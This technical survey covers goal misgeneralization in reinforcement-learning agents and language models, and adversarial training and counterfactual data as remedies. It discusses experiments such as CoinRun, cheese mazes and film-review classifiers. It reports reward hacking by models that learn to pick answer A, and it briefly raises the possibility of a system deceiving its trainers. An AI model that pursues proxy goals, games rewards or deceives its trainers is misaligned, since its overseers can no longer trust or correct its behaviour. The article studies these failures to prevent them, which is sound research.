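# Adversarial training against goal misgeneralization: methods, evidence and limits

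## Goal misgeneralization and the idea of training against it

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though they rewarded the right behaviour throughout training. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into actions) to collect more reward. One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which somebody searches for situations where the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour, and the designers train the system on them.

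The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left edge and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

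In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible, which barely changed the agent's score. The agent apparently collected coins only when it happened to run into them. It is less clear what it was pursuing instead, since "run right" and "run to the wall" both fit its behaviour. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Even in a game this simple, observers have to infer the goal from behaviour, and two parts of one system can suggest different goals.

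The true goal is what the designer wants the system to pursue, such as collecting the coin in CoinRun, and researchers usually assume that the reward measures it correctly. A proxy goal, such as running to the right, is a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour in most training situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing the corresponding task well, so the word "goal" here does not imply that the system has desires or particular inner representations.

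They also found the failure outside games. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example contained two unknowns, whose values the model had to request from the user. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8, despite an instruction in the prompt to give the value once all variables were known. The proxy goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

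### Lost capability and wrong rewards

Many systems fail in new situations because they stop working. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues used a single agent to show how this differs from goal misgeneralization. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, gaining reward for a correct visit and losing reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. Because it followed the partner so competently, it did worse than an agent acting at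 random would have.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) looked for the same distinction in language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, and every reward was correct. On test problems with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B then chose A about 99% of the time and scored 26%, roughly chance. The same model scored about 67% after training on shuffled options. The mathematical ability had not simply disappeared. In the 3-billion-parameter version, a language model acting as judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of cases, while an automatic comparison of the final numbers found only 19%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the measure, but both figures were close to zero or far lower after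 ordinary training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, although the share of right answers did not rise. In that case, the reward favoured the bad behaviour. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores poorly on its own training reward as soon as the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues briefly mention a practical test based on this difference, which is to apply the training reward to the unwanted behaviour. If the score is high, the reward needs repair. A low score suggests that the problem lies in the choice of training situations.

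The test requires knowing what reward the behavior would have received in training, and sometimes nobody knows. Shah and colleagues leave open why InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Training may have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" served as a proxy goal. But raters were told to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault.

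### Why the training data cannot decide

A toy example from Shah and colleagues illustrates the difficulty with numbers. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of price, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it accepts any weights that reproduce her choices. Alice's real weights are −1 for price, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2, as if she liked expensive night flights. The first three rows below show one of the training choices, and the last two add a choice that is not in the training data.

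| Choice | Option | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Training | One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Training | One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New | Non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New | Non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same flight in training because Alice's dislike of stops is enough to determine the choice. Another thousand choices between non-stop and one-stop flights might not distinguish the two sets. The new choice does, because Alice takes the cheap day flight while the learned weights give the other flight a higher score, which rules those weights out.

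Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the general point formally. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. Suppose one is the true objective, and the other leads to very bad results by the true objective somewhere outside training. If a training method can return any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. In practice, which solution training finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given architecture and algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

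Designers would need to know that bias well to rely on it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, and found that shape usually carried over more strongly than colour. By giving each object a single score, they could predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, though nothing in training had fixed those preferences. They also offer a method for predicting such outcomes from an agent's training history, which works well in their mazes. Still, the two similar experiments found opposite preferences, and a designer has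 little basis for guessing which one a new system will have.

The alternative is to supply the missing evidence. A counterexample is a situation in which pursuing the proxy goal does badly by the true goal. The exact version comes from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, who call it a distinguishing level, a level being one configuration of a training environment. Let $V_R(\pi,\ell)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\ell$ under the true goal $R$, and let $R'$ be the proxy goal. The level is a counterexample, with margin $C$, if some policy that is optimal for $R'$ satisfies

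$$V_R(\pi,\ell) < \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi',\ell) - C.$$

In an ordinary level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, so training there never discourages the proxy. This is why training on 100,000 varied CoinRun levels did not help. The levels had different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training data contain the information needed to tell the intended goal from the unintended one. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost it when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. Although it ate some apples in training and never received reward for a shield, it kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters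 were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended.

### Adversarial training as a loop

Adversarial training is a routine for finding counterexamples and training on them. The designers train the system, and an adversary (a person, a program or another model) searches for a situation in which it fails. The designers add that situation to the training set with the correct reward and retrain the system, and the adversary searches again. The step of adding situations to the training set worked well for Langosco's CoinRun agent, which improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin.

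The repetition matters because each counterexample rules out only some proxies. In the flight example, weights of +0.5, −5 and −3 also favour the cheap day flight, so the new choice does not rule them out, even though they wrongly reward a higher price. A second round would have to offer two non-stop day flights at different prices to expose this error. Each round also works only if the designers can train in the situation they have found and the reward there favours the true goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

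The usual mathematical form comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, drawn from the data $D$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is. The inner maximization is the adversary's job: within a permitted set $S$, find the change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the parameters to make that worst-case loss small on average. Against goal misgeneralization the adversary chooses whole levels instead of small changes, and the objective becomes

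$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\ell}\; \mathrm{Loss}(\pi,\ell),$$

where the loss measures how badly the policy does by the true goal in level $\ell$. Later sections use regret for this, the shortfall from the best return achievable in the level.

If the worst-case loss is small, no situation in the permitted set can cause a large failure. This is a much stronger assurance than good average performance, but it doesn't cover situations outside the set, and it holds only if the adversary has really found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence of this for images. They searched by repeatedly nudging the pixels in the direction that raised the loss, and searches from many random starting points ended at very similar loss values. The position of a coin or a wall in a grid can't be changed gradually in this way, so a search over levels needs other evidence that it has found the worst case.

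### Why small pixel changes are a different problem

The large literature on adversarial images shares this formula but mostly addresses a different weakness from goal misgeneralization. An adversarial change to an image is too small to alter the correct label $y$, yet the network's output changes. When the coin in CoinRun is moved, the agent should behave differently but carries on as before.

Work on image classifiers suggests that training them to ignore irrelevant changes can make them more likely to miss relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares the usual attacks, which change a classifier's answer but not what the image shows, with small alterations that change what the image shows, according to human labelers, but not the classifier's answer. Defences against the usual attacks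 made classifiers less accurate on these alterations. The result doesn't establish whether the same trade-off arises in agents that navigate mazes, but it is reason enough not to count resistance to pixel noise as evidence about an agent's goal.

### The cheese maze

Most experiments on searching for counterexamples use a maze in which a mouse has to find cheese. In the version by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the trained mouse still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the maze with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, and the following sections use their version. The true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, while the proxy goal would give 1 for reaching the top-left corner for the first time.

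When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse takes the same path whether its goal is the cheese or the corner. A level with the cheese elsewhere is usually a counterexample, but not always. If the cheese lies in the only corridor to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner picks it up on the way. An adversary that detects the mouse ignoring the cheese can keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Experimenters can also set the share of training levels with the cheese away from the corner, from zero, through one in 100,000, to all of them.

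## How many counterexamples are needed, and when in training

If the cheese is away from the corner in only one training level out of a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. Training may then fail to correct the wrong goal even though the training set contains counterexamples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a theorem about when this can happen and measured what share of counterexamples was needed to prevent it in three kinds of maze.

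The theorem and the measurements discussed here concern fixed-mixture training, also called domain randomization, which draws levels from the same distribution throughout training. In each round of the maze experiments, a program generated a new batch of levels, the agent played them, and the learning algorithm adjusted the policy to increase its average return. The procedure does not react to the agent's failures, so a kind of level that makes up 1% of the mixture at the start still makes up 1% at the end.

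### Why a small share can leave the proxy goal in place

Suppose that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are counterexamples with margin $C$. The rest are ordinary levels, where pursuing the proxy goal does not reduce the return. After training, the agent faces a mixture with a larger share of counterexamples, $\beta > \alpha$. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They call $\varepsilon$ the approximation threshold, and any policy within it could be the one that training produces.

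Theorem 1 shows that when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but has a true return there that is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy, which can be called $\pi_p$. In an ordinary level, $\pi_p$ does whatever is optimal for the proxy goal. In a counterexample, it follows a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than $C$ by the true goal, and the definition of a counterexample guarantees that one exists. A single policy can combine all these behaviours because the agent observes which level it is in. Now compare $\pi_p$ with a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for the true goal everywhere. They earn the same in ordinary levels, so the whole difference in training comes from the counterexamples:

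$$V_R(\pi^*, \text{train}) - V_R(\pi_p, \text{train}) = \alpha\,\big[V_R(\pi^*, \text{counterexamples}) - V_R(\pi_p, \text{counterexamples})\big] \le \alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

All returns lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket can't exceed 1 and the shortfall is within the tolerance. In deployment, the same calculation has $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and the bracket is larger than $C$, so the shortfall is more than $\beta C$.

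Suppose 1% of training levels are counterexamples ($\alpha = 0.01$), the tolerance is 0.02, and every deployment level is a counterexample with a margin of 0.8 ($\beta = 1$, $C = 0.8$). The proxy-pursuing policy loses at most 0.01 in training, half the tolerance, but more than 0.8 in deployment. If the best possible average return were 0.90 in both settings, the policy would score at least 0.89 in training and less than 0.10 in deployment.

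A score of 0.89 out of 0.90 would probably not worry anyone, because a mouse that always goes to the cheese by slightly roundabout routes could have the same average. The tolerance is how far training happens to end from the best achievable return, so designers don't choose it, and in a complicated environment they may not know what that best return is.

If training were perfect, even one counterexample in a million levels would be enough. A policy with the highest possible average return must be optimal in every level that has any chance of appearing, however rare. The theorem depends on the share of counterexamples, not their number. Generating ten times as many levels from the same mixture does not change $\alpha$, so it helps only if the extra training brings the policy closer to the optimum.

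Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they do not model inductive bias and that the theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. The policies within the tolerance also include one that goes to the cheese in every maze, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome. Nor does a share above $\varepsilon$ guarantee success. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $f$ of the counterexamples and loses $L$ on average in each of those. If it is optimal everywhere else, its training shortfall is $\alpha f L$, and it stays within the tolerance as long as

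$$\alpha f L \le \varepsilon.$$

With 10% counterexamples and a tolerance of 0.02, an agent could fail completely ($L = 1$) in a fifth of the counterexamples and still be within the tolerance. If it instead fails in all of them but loses only 0.8 each time, the share of counterexamples can rise to 2.5% before the average loss exceeds the tolerance. The share needed therefore depends on how much loss each mistake causes as well as on how good the training is, and training can partly succeed.

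### What fixed mixtures achieved in practice

To measure the share, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments, each on a 15-by-15 grid, and wrote two level generators for each. One produced ordinary levels and the other produced mostly counterexamples, so they could mix the two in any proportion. They trained some agents only on levels from the second generator, but otherwise the highest share they tried was 10%.

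The simplest environment, Cheese in the Corner, is the cheese maze from the previous section. In Cheese on a Dish, the maze contains a piece of cheese and a dish. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The two objects share a square in ordinary levels and are apart in most counterexamples.

Keys and Chests is a multi-step task in which the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is nearly always sensible. Levels from the other generator have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves keeps collecting them after it has enough. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on a similar game with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests,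 which only delayed its reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested every trained agent on 256 levels from the second generator. Some of these levels had no solution, so the fairest comparison is with agents trained entirely on levels from that generator. Agents trained with less than a certain share of counterexamples scored lower on the true goal. They still did well in ordinary levels and collected plenty of proxy reward in the counterexamples, which is good evidence that they could still navigate but were pursuing the wrong goal.

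| Environment | Ordinary level | Counterexample | Share of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% needed |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% needed |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% sufficient |
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin in a random place | 2% gave a large improvement |

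The last row comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained a series of CoinRun agents and varied the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They kept separate counts of agents that died or got stuck and agents that missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization became rarer still when they raised the share above 2%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that the 2% share was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun. That is slightly stronger than the original result, in which more randomization still helped. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%, so their experiment doesn't locate a threshold. A randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the agent's route to the end of the level, so the share of true counterexamples must have been somewhat below 2%.

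Training for longer is an alternative to adding counterexamples, because it should reduce the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for substantially longer in Cheese on a Dish. The agents became more robust, which is consistent with the theorem, but the gain was small, and this environment already needed the fewest counterexamples. Once an agent collects nearly all the available reward, the rare levels where it fails contribute little to each update, so progress on them can be very slow.

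### Why the share differs between tasks

The tenfold difference between environments built on the same grid, for agents with the same type of network, may be partly due to how much each mistake reduces the reward. In Keys and Chests, a mouse that wastes time on unnecessary keys can still open the chests afterwards, so $L$ is smaller than in a maze where the mouse misses the only piece of cheese. When $L$ is smaller, it takes more counterexamples to make the average loss noticeable.

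This can't be the main reason Cheese in the Corner needed ten times the share that Cheese on a Dish did, because in both mazes a mouse that pursues the proxy goal usually misses the cheese and loses the whole reward. The more likely reason is that the corner is an easier proxy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal when it relies on simpler features, suits the biases of the network and the training algorithm, or provides reward more often. The top-left corner is in the same place in every maze, and a mouse can learn to go there without recognizing cheese. The dish moves from maze to maze just as the cheese does, so finding it and working out a route to it is no easier than doing the same for the cheese.

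Keys probably have an advantage of the last kind. When there are 3 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the mouse open one more chest, and the mouse has to pick up the key first. Collecting a key is therefore a reliable sign of coming reward in nearly all of training. Neither paper tests these causes separately. An experiment could do so by making the corner harder to identify, keeping the reward lost by missing the cheese the same, and checking whether the share of counterexamples needed falls.

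The figures of 1%, 2% and 10% are of limited use as targets for a new task. They show that a few counterexamples in a hundred can be enough and that one in a hundred can be too few. A designer who already knows the proxy goal can train several agents with different shares of counterexamples and look for the share at which behaviour changes. If the proxy is unknown, the designer can't set the share deliberately, and the natural mixture may contain hardly any counterexamples. This is the main reason to let an adversary increase the share during training. In the same mazes, that approach often worked where fixed mixtures failed.

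### Which counterexamples to add

An agent may keep relying on a proxy even when a large share of its training examples are counterexamples, if those counterexamples are all alike. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in their cheese maze with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the top-right corner, and varied the region's size. Once the region was more than a few squares, most training levels had the cheese outside the exact corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

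This is probably because these levels were counterexamples to only one version of the proxy. The cheese was not in the exact corner, but a policy of going to the top-right area and then looking for the cheese still worked in all of them. A mouse that went to the corner first also lost little, because the cheese was nearby. Placing the cheese in the opposite corner would have given much stronger evidence against the proxy, because both policies do badly there.

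Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with a fixed layout and starting position, moving the cheese through 122 different squares. As the share of counterexamples in training rose, agents reached the cheese in gradually more of these squares. This fits the condition $\alpha f L \le \varepsilon$, under which an agent can be within the tolerance while still failing in some fraction $f$ of counterexamples. An average score doesn't show where the agent fails. With a map of the failures, designers can add levels where the agent still ignores the cheese, instead of adding more of every kind.

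Choosing examples carefully can also reduce the number needed. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports experiments on learning from preferences, in which a model trains on comparisons between pairs of options and may pick up an irrelevant feature that the preferred options happen to share. Adding ties, pairs in which neither option is better, stops that feature from predicting the answer. With 500 ties chosen by either of two selection methods, a neural network reached about 73.8% accuracy on clean data. A baseline method reached 71.1% with 500 ties and needed 1,500 to reach 73.7%. Selection also reduced the network's sensitivity to changes in the irrelevant features to about 0.83 on the experiment's scale, compared with 1.49 for the baseline with 500 ties and 2.77 for a network trained without ties. The threefold saving may not carry over to agents, because a tie is a weaker correction than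 a maze in which following the proxy earns no reward, but the results do show that the number of examples alone is a poor measure of how much correction a training set provides.

When the training budget is limited, designers also have to decide which situations to leave out. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem, in which the mixture of situations used in training can differ from the mixture the system meets in deployment. With a very large budget, the best training mixture approaches equal shares for every kind of situation, however common each is in deployment. With a small budget, the best mixture favors the common situations even more than deployment does and omits the rarest ones, because including a few examples of each is worse than including none.

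Whether this advice suits goal misgeneralization depends on how common the designers expect counterexamples to be in deployment. If most levels will be counterexamples, as in the maze experiments, then most of a small budget should go to them. The same result is a reason to ignore counterexamples if they will be rare. But the calculation ranks situations by frequency, and a designer may care most about a rare situation in which the proxy goal leads to disaster. That designer should aim for the worst-case objective from the previous section rather than good average performance.

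### Early or late in training

A fixed mixture spreads counterexamples evenly over training, but the loop described in the previous section tends to supply them late, since the adversary needs a trained system to find failures in. By then the system may have pursued the proxy goal for a long time, and the question is whether this makes the goal harder to change.

The most relevant evidence comes from Brown and Young's 108 maze agents. Twelve were trained in a single stage, each on a different goal object, such as a red cross or a blue ring. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different new goal object, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.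 From these choices they calculated how much each agent valued particular colours and shapes.

The two-stage agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal after the second stage, even when neither was part of the second goal, so later training did not simply replace earlier training. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

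A simplified calculation shows how all of this can happen. Suppose an agent has a value for each colour and shape, and training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until they add up to 2, leaving the other values unchanged. The numbers below are invented, but the rule resembles Brown and Young's account, in which each stage moves the agent's values to the nearest point that satisfies the current goal.

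| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red ring, then black cross | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent already values crosses when the second stage begins, so it is halfway to the required total. It needs only a small increase in the value of black, and nothing reduces the value of red. In the last row, the agent has not previously learned to value crosses or black, and it learns to value both fully. Brown and Young's actual model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others.

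For counterexamples, the finding suggests that a proxy learned early may persist and may slow the learning of the true goal. A mouse that already gets nearly all its reward by going to the corner has little to gain from learning about cheese. This is an inference, because Brown and Young changed the rewarded object rather than adding late counterexamples to a proxy. For the 108 agents behind these findings, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal object, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value the old one. A counterexample puts the two goals in competition and penalizes the wrong choice, which should weaken an old preference more effectively. The experiments may therefore overstate how persistent a proxy would be.

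There is also some evidence that timing matters little. *Selective Tie Learning* compares networks trained with ties from the start with networks given ties only after initial training. Their average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. The task was far simpler than navigating a maze and involved no sequence of actions, so the result can't establish whether timing matters for agents. Still, adding ties late resembles late correction more closely than switching to a new goal does.

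Designers who are worried that a proxy goal will persist can retrain from the start each time the adversary finds new counterexamples, mixing these in from the first step. The system then has no chance to learn the proxy before it sees the counterexamples, but each round requires a full training run. A maze agent takes little compute to retrain, so designers could compare a retrained agent with one that merely continued training to test directly whether the delay did any harm. Retraining a large model every round may take too much compute, which is one reason to collect counterexamples before training begins. Another is that early counterexamples might shape a system's goal before it can deceive its trainers.

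## Writing counterexamples by hand

Designers can write counterexamples before training begins if they already suspect which proxy the system will learn. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from classifiers, programs that assign a label to a text. A classifier can make a mistake similar to a maze agent's, although it does not pursue a goal over many steps. It can rely on a proxy feature, which accompanies the right label in training but not elsewhere. Researchers often call such a feature a shortcut or a spurious correlation.

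### Balancing a suspected proxy

Suppose a classifier is trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, and nearly all the positive reviews in its training set are about romances and nearly all the negative ones about horror films. The designers first identify genre as the proxy feature. They then write reviews that change the genre but keep the label, for instance by turning a glowing review of a romance into a glowing review of a horror film. They also turn the original review into a scathing one of the same romance, which changes the label but keeps the genre. Finally, they balance the set so that each genre has as many positive reviews as negative ones.

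The numbers below are invented. The designers start with 1,000 reviews and add one edited copy of each that has the same genre but the opposite label.

| Review | Original | Edited copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, positive | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Romance, negative | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Horror, positive | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Horror, negative | 475 | 25 | 500 |

Before the edits, guessing from the genre alone gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 reviews, or 95%. Afterwards, it gives the right label for 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. If the designers instead add only 100 reviews in which the genre points to the wrong label, guessing from the genre still gives the right label for 950 of 1,100, or 86%.

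Changing the genre of every review and keeping its label would produce exactly the same counts, but it would affect the model differently. Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edits that keep the label make a model less sensitive to changes that should not affect its answer, while edits that flip the label make it more sensitive to changes that should affect it.

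An unbalanced feature does most damage when the rest of the text leaves some doubt. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, calculate the effect for a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, assuming that the proxy feature and the relevant content are independent once the label is known. Let $f^*(x)$ be the probability that review $x$ is positive, judging by its relevant content alone, and let $M(x_s)$ be the model's estimate when the proxy feature has the value $s$. Then

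$$\operatorname{logit} M(x_s) = \operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{positive})}{P(s \mid \text{negative})},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the original 1,000 reviews, the fraction for romances is 0.95/0.05, so the genre multiplies the odds of a positive label by 19. Take a fairly unfavourable review of a romance, whose content supports only a 20% chance that it is positive. Its odds rise from 1 to 4 to 19 to 4, and the model puts the chance at 83%. After balancing, the fraction is 1 and the distortion disappears.

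Designers of current systems use the same procedure. *ROM* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a reasoning model and judges when the model has found a good enough solution to stop. The paper reports that most of the training responses were correct at the first attempt, so the detector could learn to approve whatever came first. The researchers therefore added responses with a wrong first attempt and a correct second one. Where the original first attempt was correct, another language model rewrote it into a plausible solution with a different answer.

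A proxy can also be a feature of the system's own output. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a training set in which 90% of the correct answers include an irrelevant date. The model might then insert unnecessary dates. Balancing this set would require correct answers without dates and incorrect answers with them.

### Minimal edits by paid workers

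Designers don't have to name every proxy if they can find people who can reverse an example's label by editing only the parts that determine it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They sampled 2,500 film reviews, half of them positive, and asked two crowdworkers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. The researchers rejected roughly 2% of the revisions and kept one for each of 2,440 reviews. They used 1,707 of the resulting pairs of original and revised reviews for training.

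The table gives the percentage accuracy of two classifiers. One is a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other is BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
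| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Doubling the number of ordinary reviews in the training set barely improved the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews, while adding edited reviews raised it from chance to 87.3%. Before that, the classifier's most heavily weighted words included "romantic" and "horror". Workers never changed these words, so each appeared equally often under both labels in the combined set and no longer predicted the label. Minimal edits balance every feature that the editors leave alone across the labels, including proxies that nobody has thought of.

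The last row is consistent with the earlier finding that the share of counterexamples matters. When the same 1,700 edits made up about 8% of the training set instead of half, the linear classifier lost 11 points on edited reviews. Another simple word-based classifier dropped from 91.2% to 48.4%, but BERT's score barely fell.

Testing on edited reviews favours a classifier that trained on such edits, so results on other material are more informative. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton compared five kinds of classifier on Amazon product reviews, Twitter messages and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on a mix of originals and edits gave higher accuracy than training on the same total number of reviews, all originals. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% with the mix and 80.0% with originals alone.

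They also tried natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses had reached 69% accuracy on the standard dataset, where guessing gives about a third, so the hypotheses must contain strong proxies for the right answer. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 77.8% on ordinary pairs and 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. When it was trained on an equally large mixture of ordinary and edited pairs, its accuracy fell about four points on ordinary pairs, to 73.5%, and rose 20 points on edited ones, to 64.6%.

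### Useful features that the edits leave alone

Hand edits that make a proxy uninformative can do the same to features the classifier needs. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it, and an editor turns this into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". The number of children is correct in both versions, so it looks as irrelevant to the label as genre does in the balanced set of reviews. A classifier trained on such pairs may accept a hypothesis about three children.

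Joshi and He first analysed this in a linear model. If the edits change all the useful features, training recovers the classifier that ignores the proxy. If they change only some, the trained classifier gives the unedited ones no weight. It can then perform worse than a classifier trained without edits if the edited features carry too little of the useful information.

They then sorted existing natural language inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on three types of edit.

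| Training set | Insertions | Word replacements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negations. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other types of edit, probably because this broad category includes many of them. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on a separate dataset rose.

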